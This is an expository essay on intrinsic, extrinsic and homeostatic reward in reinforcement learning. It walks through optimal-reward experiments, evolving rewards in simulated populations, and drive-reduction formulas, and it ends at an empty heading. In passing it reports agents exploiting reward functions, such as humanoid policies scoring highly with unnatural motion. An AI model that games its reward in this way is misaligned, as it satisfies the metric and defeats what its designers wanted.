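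In a follow-up, *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan examine what these rewards have in common. Defining intrinsic motivation as doing something for its own sake can be circular, so they turn to the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who emphasized novelty, surprise and complexity. They define a reward as intrinsic if it depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, whatever the information is about. For example, a program that rewards surprising inputs would work equally well if someone shuffled all the input labels, but one that rewards a full battery depends on identifying which input is the battery level.

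Oudeyer and Kaplan illustrate the difference between internal and intrinsic motivation with three children who do their homework. One child wants to avoid punishment by the parents, so the motivation is external and extrinsic. Another hopes to get a dream job, which makes the motivation internal but still extrinsic. The third enjoys the work, so the motivation is internal and intrinsic. Oudeyer and Kaplan count rewards from other people as produced outside the organism, whereas Singh and colleagues would say that the threat of punishment is outside the child and the reward signal is inside. These categories don't conflict, because Oudeyer and Kaplan apply "external" to the cause of the reward, while Singh and colleagues apply it to the signal.

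None of the children is both externally and intrinsically motivated. If "external" means that another person provides the reward, it's hard to think of such a case, because the child would be working for something separate from the homework. If "external" means that the reward depends on something outside the body, Harlow's monkeys are an example.

In *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Barto and Şimşek instead call reward extrinsic if it comes from a reward function made for one problem, such as winning at backgammon, and intrinsic if it comes from one designed to help with a wide range of problems. This distinction works well for engineers, who often write a new reward function for every task, but less well for food. Food is a specific outcome, but a rat's reward function for food isn't made for any particular maze. Barto later replaced the sharp distinction with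 a continuum from clearly extrinsic to clearly intrinsic reward.

### Intrinsic and secondary

Extrinsic reward could also be understood as primary, meaning fixed before learning starts, and intrinsic reward as secondary, meaning that things become rewarding because they predict primary reward. This would follow from the drive theory of the psychologist Clark Hull, a precursor of homeostatic reward. Hull held that bodily needs create drives such as hunger and thirst, that animals learn to repeat whatever reduces a drive, and that anything that regularly comes before the reduction becomes rewarding too. On this view, a monkey that enjoys puzzles must have learned that handling objects leads to food or something else it needs.

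Much of the evidence against Hull shows how strong curiosity can be. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach a new one. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. These findings challenge Hull's theory but don't refute it, since a learned reward can also be strong.

Two other findings are harder to explain. Children begin to explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring brings food or comfort. The chance to explore also stays attractive when no primary reward follows it, whereas a secondary reward loses its power under the same conditions.

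The standard learning rule shows how quickly a secondary reward should fade. Suppose puzzles have a learned value of 1 because they used to lead to food, but now nothing follows them. If the step size is 0.5, each session changes the value by $0.5 \times (0 - V)$, which halves it. After five sessions, it is about 0.03. Novelty also wears off, so a monkey's loss of interest in one puzzle is weak evidence that the puzzle was a secondary reward. But exploring in general keeps its appeal, which counts against Hull.

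Some psychologists tried to save drive theory by adding new drives. Harlow and his colleagues proposed a manipulation drive, and others proposed a drive to explore or to be active. Robert White objected in 1959 that this stretched the idea of a drive too far. Exploring doesn't make up for a shortage in the body, and it has no clear end point, as eating does. An animal may also seek out novelty, which increases the supposed drive, whereas in Hull's theory a decrease in drive is rewarding. White thought drive theory was incomplete rather than completely wrong, and proposed a general motivation to interact effectively with the environment.

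Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic rewards are primary rewards, like food, and so can give rise to secondary rewards. For example, a monkey might come to like the sound of the cart that brings new puzzles.

The three distinctions therefore cross. In this table, a secondary reward counts as intrinsic or extrinsic according to the primary reward it predicts:

| Example | What triggers the reward | Intrinsic or extrinsic | Primary or secondary |
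|---|---|---|---|
| A hungry rat eats cheese | Food outside and hunger inside | Extrinsic | Primary |
| A rat hears a click that usually comes before food | A sound outside | Extrinsic | Secondary |
| A monkey works on a new puzzle | The puzzle outside and the monkey's knowledge inside | Intrinsic | Primary |
| A monkey hears the puzzle cart | A sound outside | Intrinsic | Secondary |
| A mathematician thinks about a problem for fun | A thought inside | Intrinsic | Primary |
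| A pupil imagines the job that homework may lead to | A thought inside | Extrinsic | Secondary |

The reward signal arises inside the organism in all six cases. In the secondary cases it arises inside the learning agent, because the agent's value function produces it. The textbook's statement that reward comes from outside the agent applies only to primary reward.

### What the diagram leaves open

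The diagram shows where the critic is but gives no reason why it rewards one thing rather than another. An experiment by Singh and colleagues in 2004 makes the gap visible. They built a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, buttons for music and a toy monkey. Following the redrawn diagram, they gave the agent's critic a rule that rewards surprise. Whenever the light or sound in the room changed, the agent received

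$$r^{\text{int}} = \tau\,[1 - P]$$

where $P$ measures how strongly the agent's learned model predicted the event and $\tau$ sets the size of the reward. With $\tau = 1$, a completely unexpected light is worth 1. Once the agent's prediction has reached 0.9, the same light is worth only 0.1.

The agent switched the light on and off repeatedly until doing so was no longer rewarding, then moved on to harder tasks. It eventually learned to make the toy monkey cry out, which takes 14 steps and requires music, a ringing bell and a dark room. In a separate comparison, the monkey's cry also earned an extrinsic reward. An agent with both intrinsic and extrinsic rewards learned the task much faster than one with the extrinsic reward alone.

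The critic's rule uses predictions that the agent has learned, so critic and agent are less clearly separated here than in the diagram. Barto responds by counting memories, beliefs and knowledge as part of the internal environment, but this makes some of what the agent has learned part of its own environment.

The agent's curiosity was internal and intrinsic, but the researchers wrote the rule behind it and chose which events that rule covered. They could have rewarded only changes in the color of the blocks without changing the diagram. The diagram would also be the same for a rat whose critic rewarded eating sand. That rat would learn to eat sand even though its learning rule was working correctly.

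In their 2009 paper, Singh and colleagues describe reinforcement learning theory as "completely insensitive to the source of rewards", apart from a limit on their size. They see this as a strength, because the same algorithms can cover hunger, curiosity and the effects of addictive drugs, but also as a weakness, because it puts off the question of why a creature has the reward function it has. They propose judging a reward function by how well an agent that learns from it does over its whole lifetime, and they call the best one the optimal reward function.

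## Where could a reward function come from?

A reward function could come from a process that tries many reward functions and keeps the ones whose agents do well. Natural selection works roughly like this, and so does an engineer who tests several reward functions on a robot. In their 2009 paper, Singh and colleagues posed this as an optimization problem in which the agent learns from its reward signal, while a separate fitness function scores its whole lifetime from outside. The agent never has to see its fitness, and its reward function doesn't have to resemble the fitness function.

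### The optimal reward problem

The 2010 paper by Singh and colleagues defines the optimal reward function as the one with the highest expected fitness:

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\, E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

- $A$ is the agent, including its learning algorithm and all its settings.
- $R_A$ is the set of reward functions that this agent could use.
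- $P$ is the probability distribution over environments, and $E$ is one environment drawn from it.
- $\langle A(r_A), E\rangle$ is the agent living in $E$ and learning from the reward function $r_A$.
- $h$ is the history of its whole lifetime.
- $F(h)$ is the fitness of that lifetime, a single number.

Suppose the agent is a rat, its fitness is the number of pieces of cheese it eats in its life, and it is equally likely to be born in a small maze or a large one. If cheese is its only reward, it eats 10 pieces in the small maze but none in the large one, because it never finds any there. If it also gets a small reward for entering new corridors, it loses some time exploring the small maze and eats only 8 pieces there, but it eats 6 in the large one. The extra reward therefore raises its expected fitness from 5 to 7, even though entering corridors does not itself count toward fitness.

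The optimal reward function always does at least as well as a fitness-based reward, meaning one whose total over a lifetime equals $F(h)$. If fitness is the number of offspring, for example, this reward could be 1 at each birth and 0 otherwise. The guarantee is true by definition, because the optimal reward function is the best member of $R_A$, and $R_A$ has to include the fitness-based reward. It therefore isn't evidence about animals or robots. Experiments can show how often some other reward does better, and by how much.

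Which reward function is optimal also depends on everything else in the formula, including the learning algorithm, the mix of environments and the set of candidates. Singh and colleagues say their own searches look for good reward functions and aren't guaranteed to find the best one.

### A search inside a search

The formula contains two searches, one inside the other. In the experiments, the procedure is:

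1. Pick a reward function from the set.
2. Draw an environment at random and start an agent in it with value estimates close to zero.
3. Let the agent live a full lifetime, using the reward function to learn.
4. Calculate the fitness of that lifetime.
5. Repeat with many environments, average the results, and go on to the next reward function.

The inner search is ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent looks for good value estimates, which are lost when its lifetime ends. The outer search compares whole lifetimes and changes only the reward function. Singh and colleagues expected the two searches to capture different facts. If food is always in boxes but the boxes are in a different place for every agent, the reward function can encourage opening boxes, while each agent has to learn where its boxes are.

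This also explains what it means for extrinsic and intrinsic reward to lie on a continuum. A reward is more extrinsic when the rewarded behavior contributes to fitness directly, as eating does, and more intrinsic when it contributes only through a long chain of effects, as play does. Even sex is only a predictor of reproductive success, so Singh and colleagues see no sharp boundary anywhere on the continuum.

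### Hungry and thirsty

The Hungry-Thirsty experiment in the 2009 paper takes place in a 6 by 6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners differ between environments. Eating ends the agent's hunger for one step. Drinking ends its thirst, which then returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. A thirsty agent can't eat, so it has to keep going back for water. Fitness increases by 1 for every step on which the agent isn't hungry, and drinking doesn't increase it directly.

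Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions on Q-learning agents that lived for 75,000 steps. Each function assigns one number to each combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent spends most of its life hungry, so the top row matters most. In that row, being thirsty lowers the reward by an extra 0.04 per step, and fitness peaked at a thirst penalty of this size. Many reward functions beat the best fitness-based one, and all of them penalized thirst. But some reward functions made drinking so attractive that the agents didn't eat often enough. The odd-looking 1.0 for being fed but thirsty probably means little, because the agent is rarely in that state.

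The penalty probably helps because it shortens the wait for feedback. Under a fitness-based reward, drinking earns no reward of its own, so its value has to spread back from the food, step by step, as it did from the cheese to the left turn in the rat example. With a thirst penalty, the agent's reward improves as soon as it drinks. The agents still had to learn where the food and water were, and they did learn to go back and forth between the two.

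### Play before there is any food

The Boxes experiment uses the same grid with two boxes in random corners. A closed box always contains food, but the food escapes once the box is fully open. The agent therefore has to open a closed box and eat on the next step, while the box is half-open. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 per step. Fitness is the amount of food eaten.

Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. In the *constant* condition, the agent lives for 10,000 steps and food is available throughout. In the *step* condition, it lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first half of its life. These are the best reward functions from the 2010 paper:

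| Agent and boxes | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fed, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
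| Hungry, one open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best reward functions encourage opening boxes by giving a relatively high reward when a box is half-open, which happens only just after the agent has opened it. In the step condition, this reward is −0.01, which encourages opening boxes because it is higher than the usual −0.05. Only the differences between rewards matter, since adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best behavior unchanged in a task like this.

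In the step condition, an agent with the best reward function runs between the boxes and opens them during the first 10,000 steps, when it can't gain anything from doing so. Singh and colleagues call this play. Once food appears, the agent eats at a nearly constant rate because it has already learned to open boxes. An agent with the best fitness-based reward still has to learn that opening boxes leads to food, so it eats slowly at first.

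The fitness-based agent mostly stays near one box and waits for it to close, which takes 10 steps on average. The agent with the best reward function eats from both boxes, because walking to the other one usually takes less time than waiting. Agents with some other reward functions keep both boxes open even more of the time but don't stop to eat.

The researchers contributed to this result by choosing a closing probability that made moving between boxes advantageous and by letting the reward functions depend on the state of the boxes. The search found that playing with boxes was worth rewarding, which it could not have found if the reward functions had depended on hunger alone.

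### How much of the gain is better exploration?

A large part of the gain comes from the way rewards interact with the agent's starting estimates. All value estimates begin near zero. Suppose every hungry step gives a reward of −0.01 and the step size is 0.5. After the agent has tried an action once without finding food, the estimate for that action is about

$$0 + 0.5\,[-0.01 + 0.99 \times 0 - 0] = -0.005$$

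Every untried action in the same place still has an estimate within 0.001 of zero, which is now higher than the estimate for the action the agent just tried, so the agent tries those next. A small penalty for hunger therefore makes the agent search its surroundings thoroughly. If hungry steps give a reward of 0 instead, the estimates stay close to zero until the first meal, and the agent has little reason to try anything new.

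This matters for judging the experiments because Singh and colleagues compared the best reward with two versions of the fitness-based reward. The *simple* version gives 0 for hunger and did very badly. The other version can give any value for hunger, and the best values were slightly negative. The two versions differ only by a constant and a change of scale, so they favor the same behavior in the long run, and the gap in their results comes from how well the agent learns.

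The fairer comparison is with the best fitness-based reward, which already has this advantage. The best reward functions still won, so a penalty for hunger doesn't fully explain their success. But the further gain also has to do with learning. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a simple fitness-based reward could lead an agent to the fittest behavior if the agent had enough time, an unchanging environment and an algorithm that is sure to converge. For each reward function, they tried several step sizes and rates of random action and kept the best result, so a badly chosen rate of random action doesn't explain the gain. They didn't tune the starting estimates separately, so it's hard to say how much better ones could have helped a fitness-based agent.

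However, the effect of better starting estimates wears off as the agent learns. Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that they are equivalent to *shaping rewards*, which are extra rewards designed to speed up learning without changing which policies are best. In the step condition of the Boxes experiment, the agent's interest in boxes has to last through 10,000 steps without food, and the effect of a shaping reward might fade too early.

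A third experiment shows a case where exploration should never stop. A simulated bird lives in a 3 by 3 grid with three dead-end corridors, and there is a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears in another corridor. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches it and doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked. Besides a reward for eating, the search could include a reward for doing something the bird hasn't done recently:

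$$\phi_c = 1 - \frac{1}{c}$$

Here $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took this action in this place. The reward is 0 if that was one step ago and 0.98 if it was 50 steps ago.

| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average worms in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

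The bird that got most of its reward from novelty ate about 376 times as many worms as the bird whose only reward was for eating worms. The second bird did worse than random movement because its model led it to expect worms where it had found them before, and it got stuck. Nearly all of the gain in this experiment comes from exploration, and no set of starting estimates could have sustained that exploration for a whole lifetime.

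### Why limited agents need different rewards

In all three experiments, the best reward makes up for something the agent can't do. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) generalized this explanation in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. A *bounded* agent, one with limits on its memory, planning, model of the world or ability to learn, may serve its designer better if its goals differ from the designer's.

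One of their experiments varies how far ahead the agent can plan, using the same bird and corridors but letting the bird see the worm. The bird may need to look up to 8 steps ahead to plan a path to the worm. If it can look only 3 steps ahead and the worm is further away, all its options look equally good, so it moves at random. With a reward for novelty, some option within those 3 steps is always better than the others, so the bird searches systematically until it is within 3 steps of a worm.

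Sorg and colleagues found the best reward function separately for each planning depth from 0 to 9:

- At depth 0, the reward function makes no difference, because the bird doesn't plan at all and moves at random.
- At depths in between, the best reward function greatly improves performance. In some cases it does at least as well as two extra steps of planning.
- At depth 8 and above, the advantage disappears. The bird can always see its way to the worm, and the designer's own reward already leads to the best possible behavior.

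Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the same is true in general, so that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a separate reward function. Singh and colleagues quote a similar conclusion about evolution from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. If people fully understood how the world works, a desire to have as many descendants as possible would serve evolutionary fitness better than desires for food and sex. Because people don't, wanting intermediate things like food and sex gives them an evolutionary advantage.

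A good reward function can compensate for an agent's limit without removing it. In the version where the bird can't see distant worms, it got 0.0745 worms per step with the best reward function, while a bird that kept track of where it had already looked got 0.1153.

The textbook advises designers to use reward to express *what* they want, not *how* to achieve it. Singh and colleagues still consider this good advice for someone writing a reward function by hand, because agents often learn to collect rewards for subgoals without ever reaching the real goal. But the reward functions found by their searches include a good deal of guidance on how to achieve the goal, and which guidance is useful depends on the learner's weaknesses. So even if the textbook is right to keep the reward function outside the agent, designers need to know the agent to choose the best one.

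### Does a selected reward work anywhere else?

A reward function that is optimal for one mix of environments may fail in others, but Sorg and colleagues found an early sign that it can also work in a different environment. They penalized an agent for entering places that the agent's model of the world predicted badly, a penalty that Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, compares to anxiety. One world had a dark room where the agent couldn't tell where it was, and the other had a large fan that blew it off course. In the windy world, the agent collected 0.0782 worms per step with reward weights chosen for the dark-room world, 0.0806 with weights chosen for the windy world itself, and 0.0335 with the designer's reward.

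Metoyer (2026) ran a stricter test in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*. Each candidate reward was a set of 12 numbers that determined how much the agent gained from seeing something new, picking things up, dropping them, and opening or closing doors and boxes. An evolutionary search selected the best candidate on two puzzle tasks. On a third task that the search had not used, this candidate beat the task's own reward and a standard novelty reward. But agents with the selected reward solved the third task in only 4 of 20 runs, while agents with a hand-designed reward that included information about the right key and door solved it in all 20. The selected reward also gave no protection when Metoyer added an action that let the agent reset its own needs.

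The candidate with the highest score in Metoyer's evolutionary search may not be optimal. It scored 0.707 in the search but only 0.587 in new runs. A search that compares many candidates on a few noisy runs tends to choose ones that scored well by luck.

### Learning the reward function by gradient

Testing every candidate reward function takes a lot of computation. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the optimal reward framework to compare 312,130 reward functions, some with a model of pain. It simulated 300 lifetimes for each, or almost 94 million lifetimes for a single type of environment.

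Gradient methods instead start with one reward function and improve it little by little. If $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights in the reward function, each update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\,\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[F(h)]$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ measures how expected fitness would change if each weight were slightly larger, and $\beta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The weights affect fitness indirectly, by changing the agent's behavior. Sorg's algorithm, Policy Gradient for Reward Design, estimates this gradient while the agent is running, using the designer's reward to measure fitness. In several environments, the resulting agents performed better than agents given the designer's reward directly.

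Metoyer writes that Zheng and colleagues extended the approach to agents that learn their policies by gradient ascent. They later used many agent lifetimes to learn rewards that also helped other kinds of agents and agents in worlds with changed dynamics.

When these updates happen during the agent's life, its reward function is no longer fixed before learning starts. This complicates the question of whether an agent can change its own reward function. The function changes inside the machine, but the agent didn't choose the rule that changes it, and the changes serve the designer's reward, which stays the same.

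### Where does the fitness function come from?

In all of these methods, someone has to supply $F$. In *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), for example, the search can vary the reward but not the metric that evaluates the result. Singh and colleagues used the amount of food eaten as a substitute for reproductive success and noted that they could equally have used births.

In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) used a language model to evolve programs that score how interesting a mathematical concept is. These scores guide a system that invents new concepts. People didn't write the scoring programs, but they influenced which ones survived by writing a list of well-known concepts. The surviving programs were those that helped the system rediscover concepts from that list.

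The fitness function can also be a poor description of what the designer wants. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which language models write reward functions as code, test them by training agents, and revise them. One benchmark scores simulated humanoid robots on walking and crawling. Nine of 67 trained policies got more than 75% of the available score, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as high. A better search for reward functions can't correct this error, because it still optimizes $F$.

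Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that nature doesn't provide organisms with a reward function, so evolution must have produced their preferences in some other way. Evolution doesn't involve calculating a fitness function either. Some animals leave more descendants than others, and biologists describe the result as fitness. A simulation could perhaps also work without an explicit fitness function $F$.

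### A world where rewards keep evolving

Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, built such a simulation. Its inhabitants, called Ents, are simple round creatures that eat plants, mate, get hurt and die. Their lives last up to about 200 seconds of simulated time. An Ent's reward at each step is

$$R = f\,\theta_{\text{food}} + b\,\theta_{\text{offspring}} + p\,\theta_{\text{pain}} + \sum_{j=1}^{4} \Delta C_j\,\theta_j$$

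- $f$ is the amount of food it eats.
- $b$ is the number of offspring it produces.
- $p$ is pain, which includes injuries, bites and early death.
- $\Delta C_j$ is the change in its supply of each of four goods, one of which is coins.
- The $\theta$ terms are weights, and every weight except the one for pain can change from mother to child.

Each Ent inherits its mother's weights and an expectation of how much reward of each type it should have collected by a given age. When it becomes a mother, it compares the reward it has collected with that expectation. If it has collected more coin reward than expected, for example, its child inherits a slightly higher weight for coins and a higher expectation. If it has collected less, both go down. This rule favors useful weights only because Ents that waste their time have fewer children, so fewer newborns inherit their weights.

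All Ents share one neural network, which chooses their actions and learns from all their rewards. Each Ent has its own reward function, but its rewards also train the other Ents' behavior. The learning agent in this simulation therefore isn't inside any single organism.

Bailey tested the method with coins, which are useless but take time and energy to collect. Picking one up initially gave a reward of 0.3. The supply of coins then rose steadily, until a population that kept collecting them would starve or stop reproducing. These are the numbers of populations that survived:

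| What could change | Faster rise in coins | Slower rise in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Genes for body traits | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behavior | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behavior and genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behavior and reward weights | 10 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| All three | 0 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

Learning with a fixed reward delayed the collapse but never prevented it. When the reward weights could change, the weight for coins fell to 0.03 or 0.04 in the surviving populations, and the Ents left many coins on the ground. All three together failed under the faster rise, which shows that more ways to adapt aren't always better. Bailey attributes this failure to random genetic variation, which did harm before the rewards had time to adjust.

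The weights also depended on what the coins did. When coins supplied energy and made reproduction more likely, their weight rose to the maximum of 1, while the weight for food fell from 0.3 to 0.13 or lower. When coins were mildly poisonous, their weight fell to 0.01 and 9 of 12 populations survived. When the poison was stronger and the supply rose faster, none survived. In another experiment, the Ents had never seen coins and started with a weight for them close to zero. The weight stayed near zero when coins were useless but rose to 1 when they were beneficial.

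The Ents' limited ability to learn may explain part of this. Bailey notes that collecting fewer coins would have earned them more reward even under the original weights, since they would have lived longer. They died out before they discovered this. A better learner might have survived with the same reward function, just as the bird that planned 8 steps ahead needed no reward for novelty.

### Habitats

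*Habitats*, a framework from Google DeepMind published in November 2026, selects reward functions by comparing them with each other, and not by whether simulated creatures survive and reproduce. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, start with three or four reward functions, written as programs, and train a separate policy on each. They then test every policy on every reward function. If $M[k,i]$ is the score of policy $k$ on reward function $i$, the pair $i$ survives when

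$$M[i,i] = \max_k M[k,i] \quad \text{and} \quad M[i,i] > M[\text{random},i]$$

A policy and its reward are kept only if the policy is the best in the population at that reward and beats random behavior. If a policy trained to run forward scores 50 on its own reward, but a policy trained to leap forward scores 60 on the same reward, the running policy and its reward are eliminated, even if both were sensible.

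A language model called the Planner looks at the survivors and how varied their behavior is, then suggests what to try next. Another, the Mutator, turns the suggestions into new reward functions. Bolouri and colleagues ran this system in a card-playing environment and with three simulated bodies, including a hopping leg and a running cheetah. The cheetahs learned to gallop backwards, crawl and jump on the spot without being trained on the environments' own rewards.

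Behavior in the final populations was 1.8 times as varied as without the Planner, and 2.5 times as varied as when the system wrote each new reward function independently. The existing policies were also useful on ten new card tasks, where a controller trained for 10,000 rounds to choose among 15 of them beat policies trained from scratch for 20,000 rounds in about 62% of comparisons.

### Has the experimenter's standard gone?

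Bailey sets the standard for success mostly through the simulation's rules for survival, without writing a formula for a successful life. The rules determine which reward weights spread by setting how much energy food contains, how much energy moving uses and when an Ent can reproduce. Bailey also chose the items that an Ent's reward function can include, and leaves open how the Ents could add new ones.

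Some of the standard remains in the reward function itself. Bailey describes the Ents as adapting "without being explicitly encouraged to survive", but they receive a fixed reward of −1 for dying early. They also start with the highest possible weight for offspring, 1, and the weight stayed close to that in the surviving populations. The experiments show that a population that starts with a basic interest in living and reproducing can revise its reward for coins and food.

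In *Habitats*, an explicit rule determines which reward functions survive. It favors those that are distinctive and that a policy can learn in the time allowed, which has little to do with whether an agent could stay alive. The rat from the previous section whose critic rewarded eating sand would starve in Bailey's world, but it would do well under this rule if no other policy ate sand better. The reward functions also reflect the researchers' interest in variety, through the Planner's instructions, and ideas from the language model's training. Replacing Gemini 3.5 Flash with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon raised the variety of behavior in the card environment by 62%, so at least some of what looks like open-ended evolution comes from the language model.

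Still, moving the standard into rules for survival makes a difference. With an explicit $F$, the experimenter can compare any two lifetimes before running the simulation. In Bailey's world, the worth of a reward function depends on what the other Ents do, because they compete for the same food and space. One could set $F$ to the number of offspring and describe the process with the original formula, but the environments in $P$ would keep changing as the population changed.

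Bailey also argues that we can't infer the goals of such a population from its rewards. If the weight for food rose and all the others fell, the advantage might be that heavy eating starves out a rival species that would otherwise compete for space, even though eating itself would seem to be the goal.

Even the simple Hungry-Thirsty agent's reward depended on whether it was hungry, but an Ent's reward for food doesn't depend on its energy reserves. It depends only on how much the Ent eats and on the weight it inherited, so a starving Ent and a well-fed one with the same weight get the same reward for the same mouthful.

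## How does the state of the body decide what is rewarding?

Food is rewarding to a hungry animal because it brings the body closer to the state it needs, and the same food can become a punishment once the body has had enough. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proposed a reward function that captures this, unlike that of Bailey's Ents. The theory expresses Hull's drive theory mathematically and combines it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

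### Reward as a fall in drive

The theory describes the body as a list of internal variables, such as blood glucose, temperature and water. Each variable has a set point, the level that is best for the body. The drive measures how far the whole body is from its set points:

$$D(H_t) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n\right)^{1/m}$$

- $H_t$ is the state of the body at time $t$, made up of $N$ variables.
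- $h_{i,t}$ is the current level of variable $i$, and $h_i^*$ is its set point.
- $n$ and $m$ determine how steeply the drive grows as the body moves away from its set points.

The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

$$r(H_t, K_t) = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

Here $K_t$ is what the outcome adds to each variable, such as the glucose in a meal.

In a simple case, there is one variable, $n$ is 2 and $m$ is 1, so the drive is the squared distance from the set point. Suppose the set point is 10 and a meal adds 3:

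| Level before the meal | Level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| 7 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 | 12 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

The meal is the same in every row, but it is a large reward at level 4 and a punishment at level 9.

The same formula makes an agent cautious. At level 4, a guaranteed meal of 3 is worth 27. A coin flip between no meal and a meal of 6 is worth either 0 or 36, an average of 18, so the agent prefers the guaranteed meal even though both options provide the same amount of food on average.

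Needs can also compete. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behavior and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. The quadratic version can't reproduce this because it adds the needs together, but a version with $n > m > 1$ can. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, a meal that makes up a food shortage of 2 units is worth 4 to an animal with no other need. The same meal is worth only about 0.85 to an animal that is also 3 units short of water.

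### Why seeking this reward stabilizes the body

Keramati and Gutkin proved that the behavior that earns the most discounted reward is also the behavior that keeps the discounted total of the drive lowest. For any path that takes the body to its set point in $w$ steps,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{w-1} \gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{w-1} \gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

The left side is the total reward, and the sum on the right is the total drive. The starting drive, $D(H_0)$, is the same for every path, so more reward always means less drive. The proof only involves rearranging terms. Each drive along the way appears twice, with a minus sign as the end of one step and with a plus sign, discounted once more, as the start of the next.

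The theorem has two conditions. All the paths must end at the set point, and $\gamma$ must be less than 1. Three paths from level 4 show why discounting matters:

| Levels along the path | Discounted drive, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Reward, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Reward, $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 10 | 9.0 | 35.1 | 36 |
| 4, 4, 7, 10 | 44.1 | 31.6 | 36 |
| 4, 1, 4, 7, 10 | 120.7 | 23.9 | 36 |

Without discounting, nearly starving before eating gives the same total reward as eating immediately, because the later reward for recovering cancels the punishment for getting hungrier. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals discount the future. But the argument depends on defining reward as a *change* in drive. If the reward at every step were $-D$, the negative of the drive itself, an agent would prefer to eat immediately even without discounting.

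The equation also means that total reward can never exceed the starting drive, so a homeostatic agent that starts at its set point can't earn more than 0. Unlike the learning thermostat, it can only avoid losses.

An agent still has to learn which actions are bad for it, ideally without dying. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the set point with no prior knowledge. Each step outward brought a punishment, so the agents gradually drifted back, and none got further than 61 units away in 1,500 steps. Such punishments make a fatal deviation unlikely but still possible, since at least one agent would have died if a deviation of 50 units had been fatal.

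The theory also explains how animals can act before they have any need, which Hull's couldn't. In a 1980 experiment, rats were given a distinctive cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, every day for eight days. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent with homeostatic reward learned to do the same, because a small deviation from normal temperature before the injection prevents a larger one after it.

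### Needs that grow while the agent does nothing

In the original theory, the body changes only when something happens to it, so an agent could reach its set point once and then rest forever. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, let the body change continuously, whatever the agent does. Reward becomes the rate at which the drive is falling:

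$$r(t) = -\frac{d}{dt}D(H_t)$$

Resting now has a cost. If the level in the quadratic example starts at 10 and falls by 1 every hour, the agent loses 1 in the first hour and 3 in the second. The equivalence between reward and stability survives, in the form

$$V^{\pi} = D(H_t) + \ln(\gamma)\, J^{\pi}$$

where $V^{\pi}$ is the future discounted reward under a policy $\pi$ and $J^{\pi}$ is the future discounted drive. Since $\ln(\gamma)$ is negative when $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, the policy with the highest $V$ has the lowest $J$. The body no longer has to end up at its set point, but its variables must stay within bounds so that the totals are finite.

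Laurencon and colleagues tested this on a simulated creature that needed four resources from fixed places and also had to rest and sleep. At first it did not know how its body would react to its actions, and it learned this with a neural network. After training, it expected the least future deviation from its set points when it was near whichever resource it lacked. The researchers gave the creature its drive function, and it could sense only its distance from each set point, not the set point itself.

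### Taste as a forecast

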